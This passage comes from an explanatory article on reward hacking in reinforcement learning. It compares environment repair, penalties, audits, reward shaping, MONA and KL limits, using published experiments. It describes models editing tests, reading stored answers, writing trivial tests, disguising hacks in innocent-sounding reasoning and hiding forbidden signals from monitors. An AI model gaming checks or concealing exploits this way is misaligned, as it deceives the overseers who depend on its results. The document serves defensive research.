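Some audits report the share of accepted attempts that are wrong, which differs from the wrongful acceptance rate and depends on how hard the tasks are. Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of incorrect attempts and rejects 10% of correct ones. If half of all attempts are correct, 10% of the accepted ones are wrong. If only 5% are correct, 68% of the accepted ones are wrong, although the verifier hasn't changed. *TestJack* (2026) rejected 7.6% of passing attempts on SWE-bench Verified and 29.2% on SWE-bench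 Pro. The models also passed fewer tasks on Pro, 51% compared with 81%, so greater difficulty could explain part of the difference in rejection rates.

In Rad and colleagues' analysis, GRPO moves towards correct answers when the verifier accepts them more often than incorrect ones, so designers can compare verifiers by the difference between those two rates. Zeng and colleagues allow a rough comparison of this kind, because they also ran their loop without any of the checks that protect legitimate solutions. The table gives Opus 5's results on Terminal Bench, with attackers that could read the verifier's code.

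| Verifier | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks that succeed | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 93.1% | 99.3% | −6.2 points |
| Hardened with the checks | 91.2% | 63.1% | 28.1 points |
| Hardened without the checks | 71.2% | 57.5% | 13.7 points |

Some honest attempts contain mistakes, so these pass rates only approximate how the verifier treats correct and incorrect work. The verifier in the last row stops the most attacks of the three, but only 5.6 percentage points more than the one above it, and it passes 20 percentage points fewer honest attempts.

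## Repairing the environment during training

*Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training groups of agents with reinforcement learning, describes merging 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run, even though its developers had audited the environments beforehand. One public collection of tasks revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback to the agent, and another left the official solution in the project's history. Some fixes repaired broken tasks rather than closing exploits. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi also kept repairing environments during training. Neither developer compared repair with a penalty.

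Lu, Mao and colleagues made that comparison in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026), a Tencent preprint. They automated the repairs and treated each exploit the policy found as a bug report.

### How online environment repair works

1. The model makes 16 attempts at a programming task. Each attempt keeps the reward that the current verifier gives it, even if it is an exploit.
2. Execution checks examine every attempt that passed. They look for edited tests, for programs that read stored answers, and for tricks such as redefining equality so that a wrong answer counts as a match. They also rerun the program in a clean workspace to find out whether it still passes.
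3. If a check flags an attempt, the software queues the task for repair. GRPO meanwhile updates the policy as usual.
4. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, reads the task's files, the exploit and the evidence, and proposes a patch. It might make the tests read-only, move the expected answers out of the agent's reach or add tests for unusual inputs.
5. Three gates test the patch. The specification gate requires the task description and the existing tests to stay intact. The exploit gate replays the flagged attempt, which must now fail. The solution gate runs a reference solution and earlier attempts that passed without a flag, all of which must still pass. The repair model has three tries.
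6. If the patch passes all three gates, it replaces the old environment in later training steps.

The software can also copy a repair to other tasks with a similar layout, a step Lu and colleagues call propagation. These tasks have no recorded exploit to replay, so the copied repair has to pass only the specification and solution gates.

The cleaning robot's designers could do the same by hand. Suppose the robot recycles dirt all day and earns 100. They let it keep the reward but fit a lock so that the bin opens only over the chute. They check that the recycling routine no longer works and that a recorded day of honest cleaning still earns 30. If the robot tries to recycle again, it fills its bin once and earns 10. In a group with three honest days that earn 30 each, the average is 25. The recycling attempt falls 15 below that, so GRPO discourages it without a deduction.

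Training reinforces the exploit until the patch takes effect. After that, repair works only if some attempts succeed honestly, because GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which every attempt fails.

### Why a false alarm shouldn't change the environment

The execution checks sometimes flag a valid solution. The solution keeps its reward, so the mistake does no harm in that training step, but the repair model then tries to write a patch to block that solution.

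Lu and colleagues prove that no such patch can pass all the gates if the patched verifier treats all valid solutions alike. The exploit gate requires the flagged solution to fail and the solution gate requires the known good solutions to pass, so the patch would have to treat some valid solutions differently from others. In the two main repair runs, valid solutions triggered 448 repair jobs, and the gates rejected every resulting patch.

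The assumption can fail. Suppose a faulty sensor flags a day when the robot cleaned honestly but finished in the evening, and the recorded good day ended at noon. Moving the inspection to the afternoon would fail the flagged day and pass the recorded one. Because the instruction to clean the house hasn't changed, the patch could pass all three gates and still reject honest work.

Valid programs also differ in ways that a test can detect. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, compared accepted solutions with the official fixes and found 169 that behaved differently on a case the task described. An AI review judged 60 of them wrong and 91 harmless. The harmless ones differed in things such as ordering, formatting or random draws. A new test that required the official fix's exact output would reject some of them. The solution gate would catch such a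 test only if the saved solutions included one similar to those the test rejects, so the gate protects honest work better when the saved solutions are varied.

Rajan's results also show why the gates need to run the code instead of asking a model whether a patch works. A language model wrote repair tests, and 61.9% of those that ran properly failed on the official fix. When an AI judge claimed that a test blocked an exploit, it was right in only 31 of the 61 cases that could be checked by running the code. The solution gate would catch tests that reject the official fix, and the exploit gate would catch tests that block no exploit.

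### Repair compared with penalties

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 256 programming tasks that they built in eight families, each with its own weakness, such as editable tests or expected answers left in the workspace. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model to imitate 8,000 honest solutions and 3,000 hacks, so it could already cheat. Each main run lasted 160 GRPO steps and contained 40,960 attempts.

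Afterwards, the researchers gave each model eight attempts at each of 120 new tasks. They left the loopholes in these tasks open and used a separate check to decide which solutions were correct. Pass@8 is the share of tasks with at least one correct solution among the eight attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains how to estimate it from other numbers of attempts, but with eight it can be calculated directly.

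Pass@8 is the share of tasks a model solves at least once in eight attempts. Before reinforcement learning, 9.1% of the model's attempts were correct and its Pass@8 was 24.2%. If every attempt had had the same 9.1% chance of success, Pass@8 would have been about 53%, so the correct attempts must have been concentrated on relatively few tasks.

In the table, cumulative hacking is the average share of hacks among all attempts during training.

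| Method | Cumulative hacking | Hacking on new tasks | Pass@8 on new tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No mitigation | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| Limit on how far the policy can move from its starting point | 30.5% | 79.4% | 22.5% |
| Penalty, judge reads full output including reasoning | 39.6% | 86.9% | 24.2% |
| Penalty, judge reads only code | 0.25% | 0.0% | 39.2% |
| Penalty from execution checks | 0.14% | 0.0% | 38.3% |
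| Removing flagged tasks | 44.6% | 89.4% | 21.7% |
| Masking flagged attempts | 0.23% | 0.1% | 40.0% |
| Hardening before training | 37.2% | 84.7% | 20.8% |
| Hardening before training, with propagation | 0.05% | 0.3% | 41.7% |
| Repair during training | 0.30% | 0.2% | 44.2% |
| Repair during training, with propagation | 0.06% | 0.0% | 46.7% |

An accurate penalty, based on execution checks, also stopped the hacking: the trained model never hacked the new tasks, even though it could have. But after repair with propagation, the model honestly solved 56 of the 120 tasks at least once, compared with 46 after the execution penalty, 47 after the penalty based on code and 48 after masking.

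The models that kept hacking scored low because they made few honest attempts. The model trained without mitigation hacked in 83% of its attempts at the new tasks, so its Pass@8 doesn't show how many tasks it could have solved with the loopholes closed.

Most of the improvement over hardening came from protecting more tasks. Before training, the repair model fixed only 9 of the 256 environments, and hacking emerged during training as usual. Copying repairs to similar tasks protected 192 environments and raised Pass@8 from 20.8% to 41.7%. Repair during training protected all 256 and added another 5 percentage points, or six tasks.

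Hacking stayed rare in the hardened run even though a quarter of the training environments (64) were still vulnerable. Lu and colleagues suggest that closing the loopholes in the other three quarters kept hacking from spreading. Designers may therefore not have to find every loophole before training, as long as they close most of them early.

### One training run per method

Lu and colleagues ran each method once, with the same random seed, and calculated confidence intervals by resampling the test tasks. The intervals therefore don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. The interval for Pass@8 is 37.5% to 55.0% for repair with propagation and 30.0% to 46.7% for the execution penalty. A paired comparison across tasks favours repair over the execution penalty (p = 0.015) and, more narrowly, over masking (p = 0.043).

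Such a result can change when training is repeated. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of checking for hacks across three seeds. The difference in accuracy on new problems was −2.1 percentage points in one seed, zero in another and +2.2 in the third. The intervals for both nonzero differences excluded zero, so a single run could have made either method look clearly better.

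In Lu and colleagues' study, repair did not always give a higher Pass@8 than the code-based penalty. Delaying each repair by 20 steps gave 45.0%, but delaying it by 50 steps gave 39.2%, the same as the penalty. Hacking stayed below 0.4% in both runs. The longer delay may have harmed learning, or that run may have gone worse by chance.

The results across variants are more encouraging. The five runs that used repair from the start (excluding the run with the 50-step delay) scored between 44.2% and 46.7%, while no other method scored above 41.7%. Although these five runs all used the same seed, they make it less likely that the advantage came from one lucky run.

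The advantage disappeared on 64 other tasks with two kinds of loophole not seen in training. Repair with propagation and the penalty based on code both produced correct solutions in 54.1% of attempts, and neither model hacked. Lu and colleagues think these tasks were easier, so mistaken penalties during training mattered less.

### Why the penalties may have taught the model less

The execution-check penalty withheld the reward from every flagged attempt, including many that were correct but slow. Normal scoring allowed up to 30 seconds for the full test suite, but the rerun in a clean workspace allowed only 8 seconds, so a valid program could pass its tests and then lose its reward.

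This penalty hit more than ten times as many valid solutions as hacks. Hacks made up about 57 of the run's 40,960 attempts (0.14%), so several hundred valid solutions must have lost their reward. That is a small share of all attempts, but it can matter on hard tasks. If only one of 16 attempts solves the task and the check flags it, GRPO has no success to reinforce. If two attempts solve it and the check flags one, GRPO reinforces one correct solution and discourages the other.

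A longer time limit for the rerun might have prevented many of these mistakes, but Lu and colleagues didn't test one. So their comparison is good evidence that this detector's errors do less harm with repair than with a penalty, but it doesn't show how a penalty would perform with a better detector.

The judge that read only code made a different mistake, classifying 5.6% of valid solutions as hacks because it didn't have the model's reasoning to explain unusual helper functions. It penalised about 86 valid solutions for every exploit it caught, partly because exploits had become rare. Once a penalty has stopped the hacking, almost everything the monitor flags is a valid solution, and penalising those solutions still deprives the model of useful training.

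Masking is a form of screening. Lu and colleagues report that 18.2% of groups in the masking run had no differences in reward to learn from, which they attribute to exploits dominating hard tasks. But the run had only about 94 hacks, far too few to dominate that many of its 2,560 groups. Masked valid solutions, or tasks on which every attempt failed, more likely explain most of them.

As in the experiments by Wong and colleagues, task difficulty affected hacking. Without mitigation, early hacking emerged 2.4 times faster on the hardest tasks than on the easiest. With repair and propagation, the pass rate on hard training tasks rose to more than eight times its initial level.

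### Removing tasks and repairing too late

Designers might instead remove every task in which a check flags an attempt. Even a small error rate then removes many training tasks. If the check wrongly flags 5% of valid solutions and all 16 attempts at a task are valid, the task has a 56% chance of being removed on a single visit. In the experiment, this quarantine removed 251 of the 256 tasks by step 55.

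Hacking broke out two steps later, and the final model hacked more often than the one trained without any mitigation. Lu and colleagues don't explain why the last five tasks stayed in training when most attempts at them were hacks, so the result may partly depend on how they implemented the quarantine. Losing the other tasks is still reason enough to avoid the method.

Repair also worked badly when it started late. Lu and colleagues took a model that had learned to hack under the penalty on full output and trained it with repair for another 80 steps. Hacking on the training tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps. But on the new tasks, where the loopholes were still open, 85.7% of attempts were hacks.

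The two results are consistent because an attempt counts as a hack only if it passes the tests. A patch that defeats an exploit lowers the measured rate at once, even if the model keeps trying the exploit. Measuring cumulative hacking during training therefore favours repair over penalties, which leave the exploit working. The evaluations on new tasks compare the two methods more fairly.

The habit may also have been hard to remove with GRPO, because a group in which all 16 attempts try the defeated exploit contains no honest success to reinforce.

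### What the guarantee against hiding covers

The penalty on full output failed because the model learned to make its hacks sound innocent. In one attempt it described loading the stored test answers as "preheating" a cache. The judge's recall fell below 1% after step 67, and the share of passing attempts whose code matched their reasoning dropped from 96.8% to 32.2%. With environment repair, this share stayed above 99.9%.

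Lu and colleagues prove that repair gives the model no incentive to disguise its reasoning within a training step. The reward depends only on the code that runs, so two attempts with the same code earn the same reward, even if their reasoning or comments differ. The execution penalty should share this advantage, since it doesn't depend on the reasoning either.

The proof doesn't cover multiple training steps. The patch removes the reward only from exploits that the checks catch, so over many steps training can shift towards exploits that they can't detect, just as it can under a penalty. Code that the checks overlook helps an exploit keep its reward, but innocent wording doesn't.

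An experiment on 32 other tasks shows how this can happen. The researchers had already locked down the tests and the workspace, but each task had only two or three visible test cases. One puzzle's test cases used the numbers 3 and 7, and the correct answer for both was 1. The model wrote a program that returned 1 for every number that is one less than a power of two, which is wrong for 15. The program didn't edit any tests or read stored answers, so the usual execution checks missed it. Repair based on those checks left cumulative hacking at about 22%.

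Lu and colleagues then added a check that runs the passing attempts on five new inputs. If the outputs differ on an input, at least one attempt must be wrong, and the repair model writes a test for that input, with the expected answer taken from the reference solution. This reduced hacking to 2.1%. Pass@8 was 35.0% with or without the added check, so the reduction in hacking didn't lead to more solved tasks in this 60-step run.

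### Auditing where exploits pay most

Designers may have a reliable way to recognise hacks but lack the resources to use it on every attempt. Li and colleagues studied how to allocate a limited number of these checks. They kept the exploitable verifier and penalised the hacks they caught, so their method makes a penalty more effective rather than repairing the environment.

They use the fact that GRPO reinforces a hack most when few other attempts in its group pass. If k of K attempts pass and the rest fail with equal rewards, each passing attempt's reward is this many standard deviations above the average:

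√[(K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk)]

With 16 attempts, this falls from 3.75 when a hack is the only pass to 0.25 when 15 attempts pass. Li and colleagues therefore audit the groups with the fewest passes first, and continue until they have checked a set fraction of all passing attempts.

They also choose the penalty to reverse GRPO's update. If a pass earns *a* and a failure earns *b*, a caught hack receives 2*b* − *a*. In the coding environment from Wong and colleagues, *a* is 3.5 and *b* is 0.5, so a caught hack receives −2.5. Without an audit, in a group of four hacks and twelve failures, each hack's reward is 1.68 standard deviations above the group average and each failure's is 0.56 below it. If the designers only withhold the reward for passing, all 16 attempts earn 0.5 and the group has no effect on the update. If the hacks receive −2.5, their rewards are 1.68 standard deviations below the average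 and the failures' are 0.56 above it.

Li and colleagues began with a model that already hacked in 24% of attempts and trained it for 40 more steps, auditing about a third of the passing attempts. Auditing the groups with the fewest passes nearly eliminated hacking within about ten steps in all three seeds. Auditing random groups with the same penalty left hacks at 36% to 52% of attempts in the last ten steps, compared with 53% without audits. The targeted method also used about half as many strong checks, because fewer attempts passed once hacking had nearly stopped. It didn't detectably improve accuracy on new coding problems.

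Withholding the reward was much less reliable than subtracting from it. Even when the researchers audited every passing attempt, withholding left hacking rates late in training at 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4% in three seeds, while subtracting eliminated hacking. The penalties in Lu and colleagues' experiment only withheld the reward and still worked, but they applied from the start of training, before hacking was common.

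Raising the penalty didn't make up for too few audits. When Li and colleagues checked only 10% of passing attempts, hacking stayed above 40%. Lowering a caught hack's reward from −2.5 to −11.5 reduced hacking to 2.0% for a while. But it rose to 10.2% by the end of the run, and to 44.9% when they continued training. Checking 20% of passing attempts with the original penalty reduced hacking to below 0.3% in both seeds they tried.

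The method depends on a strong check without blind spots that the model could learn to exploit. Both environments that Li and colleagues used had a reliable check that took few resources to run, so they haven't tested the method with the resource-intensive or imperfect checks that designers would often have to use sparingly.

In Lu and colleagues' comparison, this method used 12,160 strong checks. Cumulative hacking was 0.17% and Pass@8 was 40.0%, similar to the other successful penalties. Repair with propagation used no strong checks during training and solved eight more of the 120 tasks, although its solution gate did use reference solutions. A version that replaced these with the model's own unflagged solutions reached a Pass@8 of 45.8%.

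## Changing what the reward pays for

Lu and colleagues repaired the environment without changing the reward. Designers can also change the reward so that an exploit remains possible but earns no reward. The cleaning robot's designers, for example, can do this without locking the bin.

### Paying for a change in the house

Suppose the designers measure the dirt on the floor and reward the robot based on how it changes. They assign each state of the house a number called its potential, which here is minus the number of units of dirt on the floor. The house starts the day with a potential of −30, and a clean floor has a potential of 0. The robot's reward is the change in potential, so it is positive when the floor gets cleaner and negative when it gets dirtier.

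The robot now earns 10 for collecting a load of 10 units, loses 10 if it tips the load onto the floor, and earns the 10 back by collecting it again, so it gains nothing by dumping the load and re-collecting it. If it knocks over a plant pot and spills 10 units of soil, it loses 10 and recovers them by cleaning up, so the designers don't have to anticipate that kind of accident.

This reward penalizes tipping dirt onto the floor in proportion to the amount tipped. With a fixed penalty, the designers had to find out that anything below 10 was too small. If they later fitted a bin that holds 20 units, a penalty of 11 would stop working, because each tip would subtract 11 from the reward and make room to earn another 20. Rewarding changes would subtract 20 for that tip and only 2 for an accidental spill of 2 units.

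The robot's total reward for the day is 1 for each unit of net reduction in the dirt on the floor. A robot that leaves one of the 30 units gets 29 instead of the 0 it got under the pass-or-fail inspection, so a nearly clean house now gives GRPO a higher reward than an untouched one.

The designers now need a sensor that covers the whole floor, including under the rug. Dumping dirt and cleaning it up again earns no net reward, but a robot that has finished cleaning has no reason to avoid doing this unless the designers also subtract a little reward for the time or electricity it uses.

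### Potential-based shaping

Researchers first studied such payments for a different purpose. An agent learns slowly if its only reward comes at the end of a long task, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way, which is known as reward shaping. The agent may then pursue the smaller rewards and neglect the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out when this can't happen, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The added reward for moving from state s to state s′ has to take the form:

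F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ is the potential, which designers can choose freely, and γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. Over T steps, the added rewards sum to:

γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

Every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these cancel and the agent's route doesn't affect the total. That leaves the starting potential, which is the same whatever the agent does, and a final term. If the task never ends and γ is below 1, the final term shrinks to zero. If the task ends, the designers have to set the potential of every final state to zero. Every policy then gains the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

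The γ in the formula matters when the agent discounts later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the designers reward the plain difference in potential. An agent that gains 10 and loses 10 one step later comes out ahead by 1, because the loss counts for only 9. With γ in the formula, a round trip is worth exactly as much as standing still for the same number of steps.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

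In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) taught an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. When they rewarded it for progress towards the goal, it learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward repeatedly. Suppose each metre closer earns 1 and each metre further away earns 0. A loop that goes 20 metres closer and then 20 metres back earns 20 per lap. If the reward is instead the change in a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal, the way back earns −20 and the lap earns 0 in total. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known failures of shaping to rewards that don't come from a potential.

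Designers also have to reward the change in the potential rather than its level. An agent that earned reward every second for being near its goal might earn more by waiting beside it than by reaching it and ending the task. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of robot locomotion, compares rewarding the change with rewarding the level.

### Adding to a faulty reward or replacing it

Ng and colleagues' guarantee is a drawback when the original reward is wrong, because an exploit that is the best policy under that reward remains the best after correct shaping. The table compares three rewards for the cleaning robot, all without discounting. The middle column adds shaping to the dirt counter and sets the potential to zero at the end of the day, as the theorem requires. The last column drops the counter and rewards only changes in the dirt on the floor.

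| What the robot does | Dirt counter | Counter plus shaping | Change in floor dirt only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recycles one load all day | 100 | 130 | 10 |
| Stops with a full bin | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Empties the plant pots | 100 | 130 | 0 |
| Cleans as intended | 30 | 60 | 30 |

Shaping adds 30 to every row, so the robot that recycles one load still leads honest cleaning by 70. That robot receives 10 for the load it removes from the floor and another 20 when the potential rises from −20 to zero at the end of the day, which rewards it for the dirt it left behind.

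The last column works because it breaks both rules. It removes the faulty reward and leaves the final potential at whatever level the robot achieved. The total reward then depends only on how clean the floor is at the end of the day.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* gives another way to see why shaping can't repair a reward. Many learning methods keep an estimate, the Q-value, of how much reward will follow each action. Wiewiora proves that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping that has the potential added to its initial Q-values. Shaping therefore changes where the agent's estimates start, which can help the robot find either the chute or the recycling trick sooner.

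### Capping the reward

Capping the reward is simpler. If the dirt counter stops adding reward at 30 units, recycling dirt can no longer earn more than honest cleaning. But collecting the same 10-unit load three times also earns 30 and leaves 20 units on the floor, so the exploit and honest cleaning earn the same reward. As in the experiments by Moya and colleagues, an exploit can still displace correct answers when it earns no more than they do. The cap also has to match the amount of dirt in the house, because a robot with 45 units to collect would have no reason to continue past 30.

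Designers could instead make the reward level off gradually. If each load earns half as much as the one before, three loads earn 17.5 and ten earn just under 20, so the exploit's lead falls from 70 to about 2.5. A small charge for electricity could then outweigh that lead. Without such a charge, training reinforces a single day of recycling among honest ones as strongly as before, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

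### Adding a second measure of quality

A reward that measures only part of the intended objective encourages the system to neglect the rest. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in language models that must answer a request while obeying a constraint, such as including exactly five numbers. A program can check the constraint but not the quality of the answer. Given one request without the constraint, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a substantive explanation, which three AI judges rated 9.33 out of 10. With the constraint added, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the check but was rated 2.00.

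Training on the check alone makes this worse. In five setups with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, it raised the average constraint score from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, while answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. The damage was greatest on the kinds of constraint that were initially hardest for the models.

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify what the reward leaves out. For a request x, a constraint c and a response y:

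p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) · p(y | x)

The check is a proxy for the first factor, whether the response meets the constraint. The reward leaves out the second factor, how likely the response would be as an answer to the request alone. Adding a bonus that rises with this likelihood, as estimated by the model from before training, created a new exploit. The model learned to write long, repetitive answers because repeated phrases are easy to predict.

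Their correction, CALIF, rewards a likelihood within a certain range. Before training, the model answers each request once with the constraint and once without it. The researchers calculate how likely each answer is given the request alone, and use the two values as a floor and a ceiling:

- Below the floor, a response earns only its reward from the check.
- Between the floor and the ceiling, it earns a fixed bonus of 0.1 as well, provided it meets at least one constraint.
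- Above the ceiling, it earns 0, even if it meets every constraint.

The table shows what each part contributed for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B. Length is in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

| Reward | Constraint score | Quality | Length |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Check only | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Check plus a bonus that rises with likelihood | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
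| CALIF without the floor | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the ceiling | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |

Without the ceiling, CALIF's bonus is capped. It stays flat once a response clears the floor, so the model gains nothing by being even more predictable. This did far less harm than the rising bonus, but quality still fell below its starting level. Very predictable answers clear the floor most reliably, which may be why the model kept drifting towards them. Quality recovered only when the ceiling removed the whole reward for such answers, so the second measure still needed a penalty.

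Across the five setups, CALIF raised the average constraint score to 34.64 and left quality at 4.59. Its gain in constraint scores was less than half the gain from training on the check alone, although some of that larger gain came from answers that ignored the request. On three other instruction-following benchmarks, CALIF improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on the check alone did so in 14. A stronger limit on how far the policy could move also preserved Qwen3-1.7B's quality, but raised its constraint score only to 23.00.

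An AI judge can supply the second measure instead. Yoon and colleagues gave the same bonus to answers that a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, rated above average. In the two setups they tested, this produced higher quality ratings than CALIF and slightly lower constraint scores. The training judge used the same instructions as the judge that evaluated the results, which favours this method in the comparison. CALIF doesn't need a second model, but it relies on the original model already answering requests well without a constraint.

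### Replacing later rewards with approval

Some exploits take several steps, and the early steps earn nothing by themselves. The cleaning robot tips out its dirt because it will earn reward for collecting it later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, cut that connection. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, changes what each action earns:

- In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for its immediate reward plus all the later rewards it leads to.
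- In MONA, an action gets credit for its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later.

The overseer gives this score without observing what the action leads to. Under MONA, the robot gets no immediate reward for tipping dirt onto the carpet, and an overseer who sees no use in it adds none. Emptying the bin into the chute also brings no immediate reward, so the robot learns to do it only if the overseer approves. The robot can still plan ahead, but training reinforces only plans that make sense to the overseer.

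The researchers tested MONA in three environments that they had designed to allow exploits of this kind.

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for writing valid, correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole task, and for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests. For a task about removing repeated items from a list, it tested only the empty list and wrote a program that always returned an empty list. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, it earned less reward but did better on the separate tests. The results held across ten random seeds.

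In the loan environment, the model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only its summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The data was constructed so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and the monitor rarely penalised it. With MONA, the model made about the best decisions possible without nationality, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect them.

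Both versions in the loan environment had the same monitor and penalty. The penalty merely displaced the exploit when the summary also earned credit for the later decision, but it worked when MONA removed that credit, so the improvement didn't come from better detection.

The last environment was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera with one box and pushed both boxes in, which doubled its reward. An agent trained with MONA pushed in a single box. When the researchers made the approval scores less accurate, a fully short-sighted agent failed more often. Letting it look a few steps ahead restored good performance without the exploit, but letting it look much further ahead brought the exploit back.

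Approval has to come from a prediction. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers calculated approval by giving each summary to a frozen copy of the model and scoring the copy's decision. The model again learned to hide nationality in the summary, because the copy responded to the summary's tone.

MONA can also miss good strategies that an overseer wouldn't approve. Farquhar and colleagues point to a move by AlphaGo, the Go-playing system, that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would not have approved the move, so MONA would probably not have found it. Whether that matters depends on how far designers trust the reward. A surprising strategy that wins at Go is a good one because the score is exactly right, but where the reward is imperfect, such a strategy may be an exploit.

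MONA also does not prevent exploits that take only one step. In the programming environment, the model could still have written code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. An agent can also gain by misleading the overseer about a single action. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA is probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025, and recommend better monitoring for them instead. They intend MONA for agents whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

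### Why no imperfect reward is completely safe

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved that, under a strict definition, no useful reward can be simpler than the intended objective and never lead away from it. They call a reward hackable if it ranks some policy above another and the intended objective ranks those two the other way round. Over all policies that may act at random, a reward is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the intended objective does, or if it gives every policy the same score, which makes it useless.

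Even the cleaning robot's improved reward fails this standard, because it measures dirt removed from the floor, whereas the designers want dirt removed from the house. A robot that cleans the floor but keeps its last load in the bin gets a reward of 30, although only 20 units have left the house. A robot that cleans properly on five days out of six and does nothing on the sixth gets an average reward of 25 and removes an average of 25 units. The first robot therefore gets the higher reward, even though the second better meets the designers' objective.

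The proof for policies that can pick a strategy at random uses the same construction. Mixtures of the best and worst policies form a scale from 0% to 100%. The robot with the full bin is at 100% on that scale under the reward and at 67% under the intended objective. Any mixture between those two points, such as the robot that works five days in six, ranks below the full-bin robot under the reward but above it under the objective. The gap disappears only if every policy is at the same point under both, and in that case the reward and the objective rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues reach the same result for policies that choose each action from the current state alone, but the argument is longer.

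If a unit in the bin counted as half as bad as a unit on the floor, the reward for keeping the last load would fall to 25, which is still more than 20. The reward measures what the designers wanted only when it counts the two kinds of unit equally.

The theorem depends on policies being able to act at random. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean three equally important rooms but earns reward only for the attic and the bedroom. This reward is unhackable if the robot always does the same thing, but not if it can act at random. For example, it might clean the kitchen every day and the attic on half of them, which averages 1.5 rooms and a reward of 0.5 a day. Switching to only the attic would raise its reward to 1 but lower the number of rooms cleaned to 1. For any finite set of policies that differ in what they do, there is an unhackable reward that is imperfect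 but still useful. Considering only policies that earn nearly the highest possible reward doesn't help, because that set still contains infinitely many random variations.

The theorem guarantees only that a disagreement exists. The disagreement may be small, and training may never find it. Hacking the unimproved dirt counter could leave the whole house dirty, whereas hacking the improved one by keeping the last load in the bin leaves 10 units inside. Both rewards are hackable, but designers should still much prefer the improved one. The definition also counts harmless disagreements. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, yet a policy that did so and left the dishes dirty would be enough to make the reward hackable. They also cite experiments by Alexander Pan and colleagues, who deliberately constructed imperfect rewards and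 found reward hacking in five of nine settings.

The theorem also gives no reason to prefer penalties over other changes to the reward. Subtracting a penalty produces another reward, which is also hackable unless it ranks every policy correctly. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers who optimise a reward must prevent hacking by restricting which policies the system can adopt or how hard training optimises the reward. They also recommend checking a trained policy before deploying it.

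## Changing how the system learns from the reward

Designers can restrict the policy or the optimisation, as Skalse and colleagues advise, without blocking the exploit or reducing its reward. They can limit how far training moves the policy, or change which parts of the model learn from an exploit and what instructions the model is given while it learns.

### Charging for distance from a reference policy

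The most common limit is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Designers keep a copy of the policy from before training, called the reference policy, and charge the trained policy for moving away from it. They charge for any change in behaviour, useful or not, so they don't need a monitor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective, which training tries to maximise:

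average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

Designers choose the weight β. A response that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy costs about 2.3β each time the policy gives it. The policy that maximises the objective gives each response a probability proportional to:

reference probability × e^(reward / β)

Suppose the cleaning robot's reference policy stops with a full bin on 89.9% of days, cleans as intended on 10% and recycles dirt on 0.1%. The original dirt counter gives these behaviors rewards of 10, 30 and 100. The table shows the best policy for three values of β.

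| β | Stops with a full bin | Cleans as intended | Recycles dirt |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 85.3% | 14.2% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 71.3% | 21.6% | 7.1% |
| 10 | 9.2% | 7.6% | 83.2% |

A large β keeps recycling rare, but it also keeps the robot close to its old habit of stopping early. No value of β makes the robot clean properly on more than 23% of days. If the designers could detect recycling and withhold all the reward for it, the robot would clean properly on more than 99.9% of days with a β of 2. GRPO rescales rewards, so the same β would have a different effect there, but the designers would still have to choose between less recycling and less early stopping.

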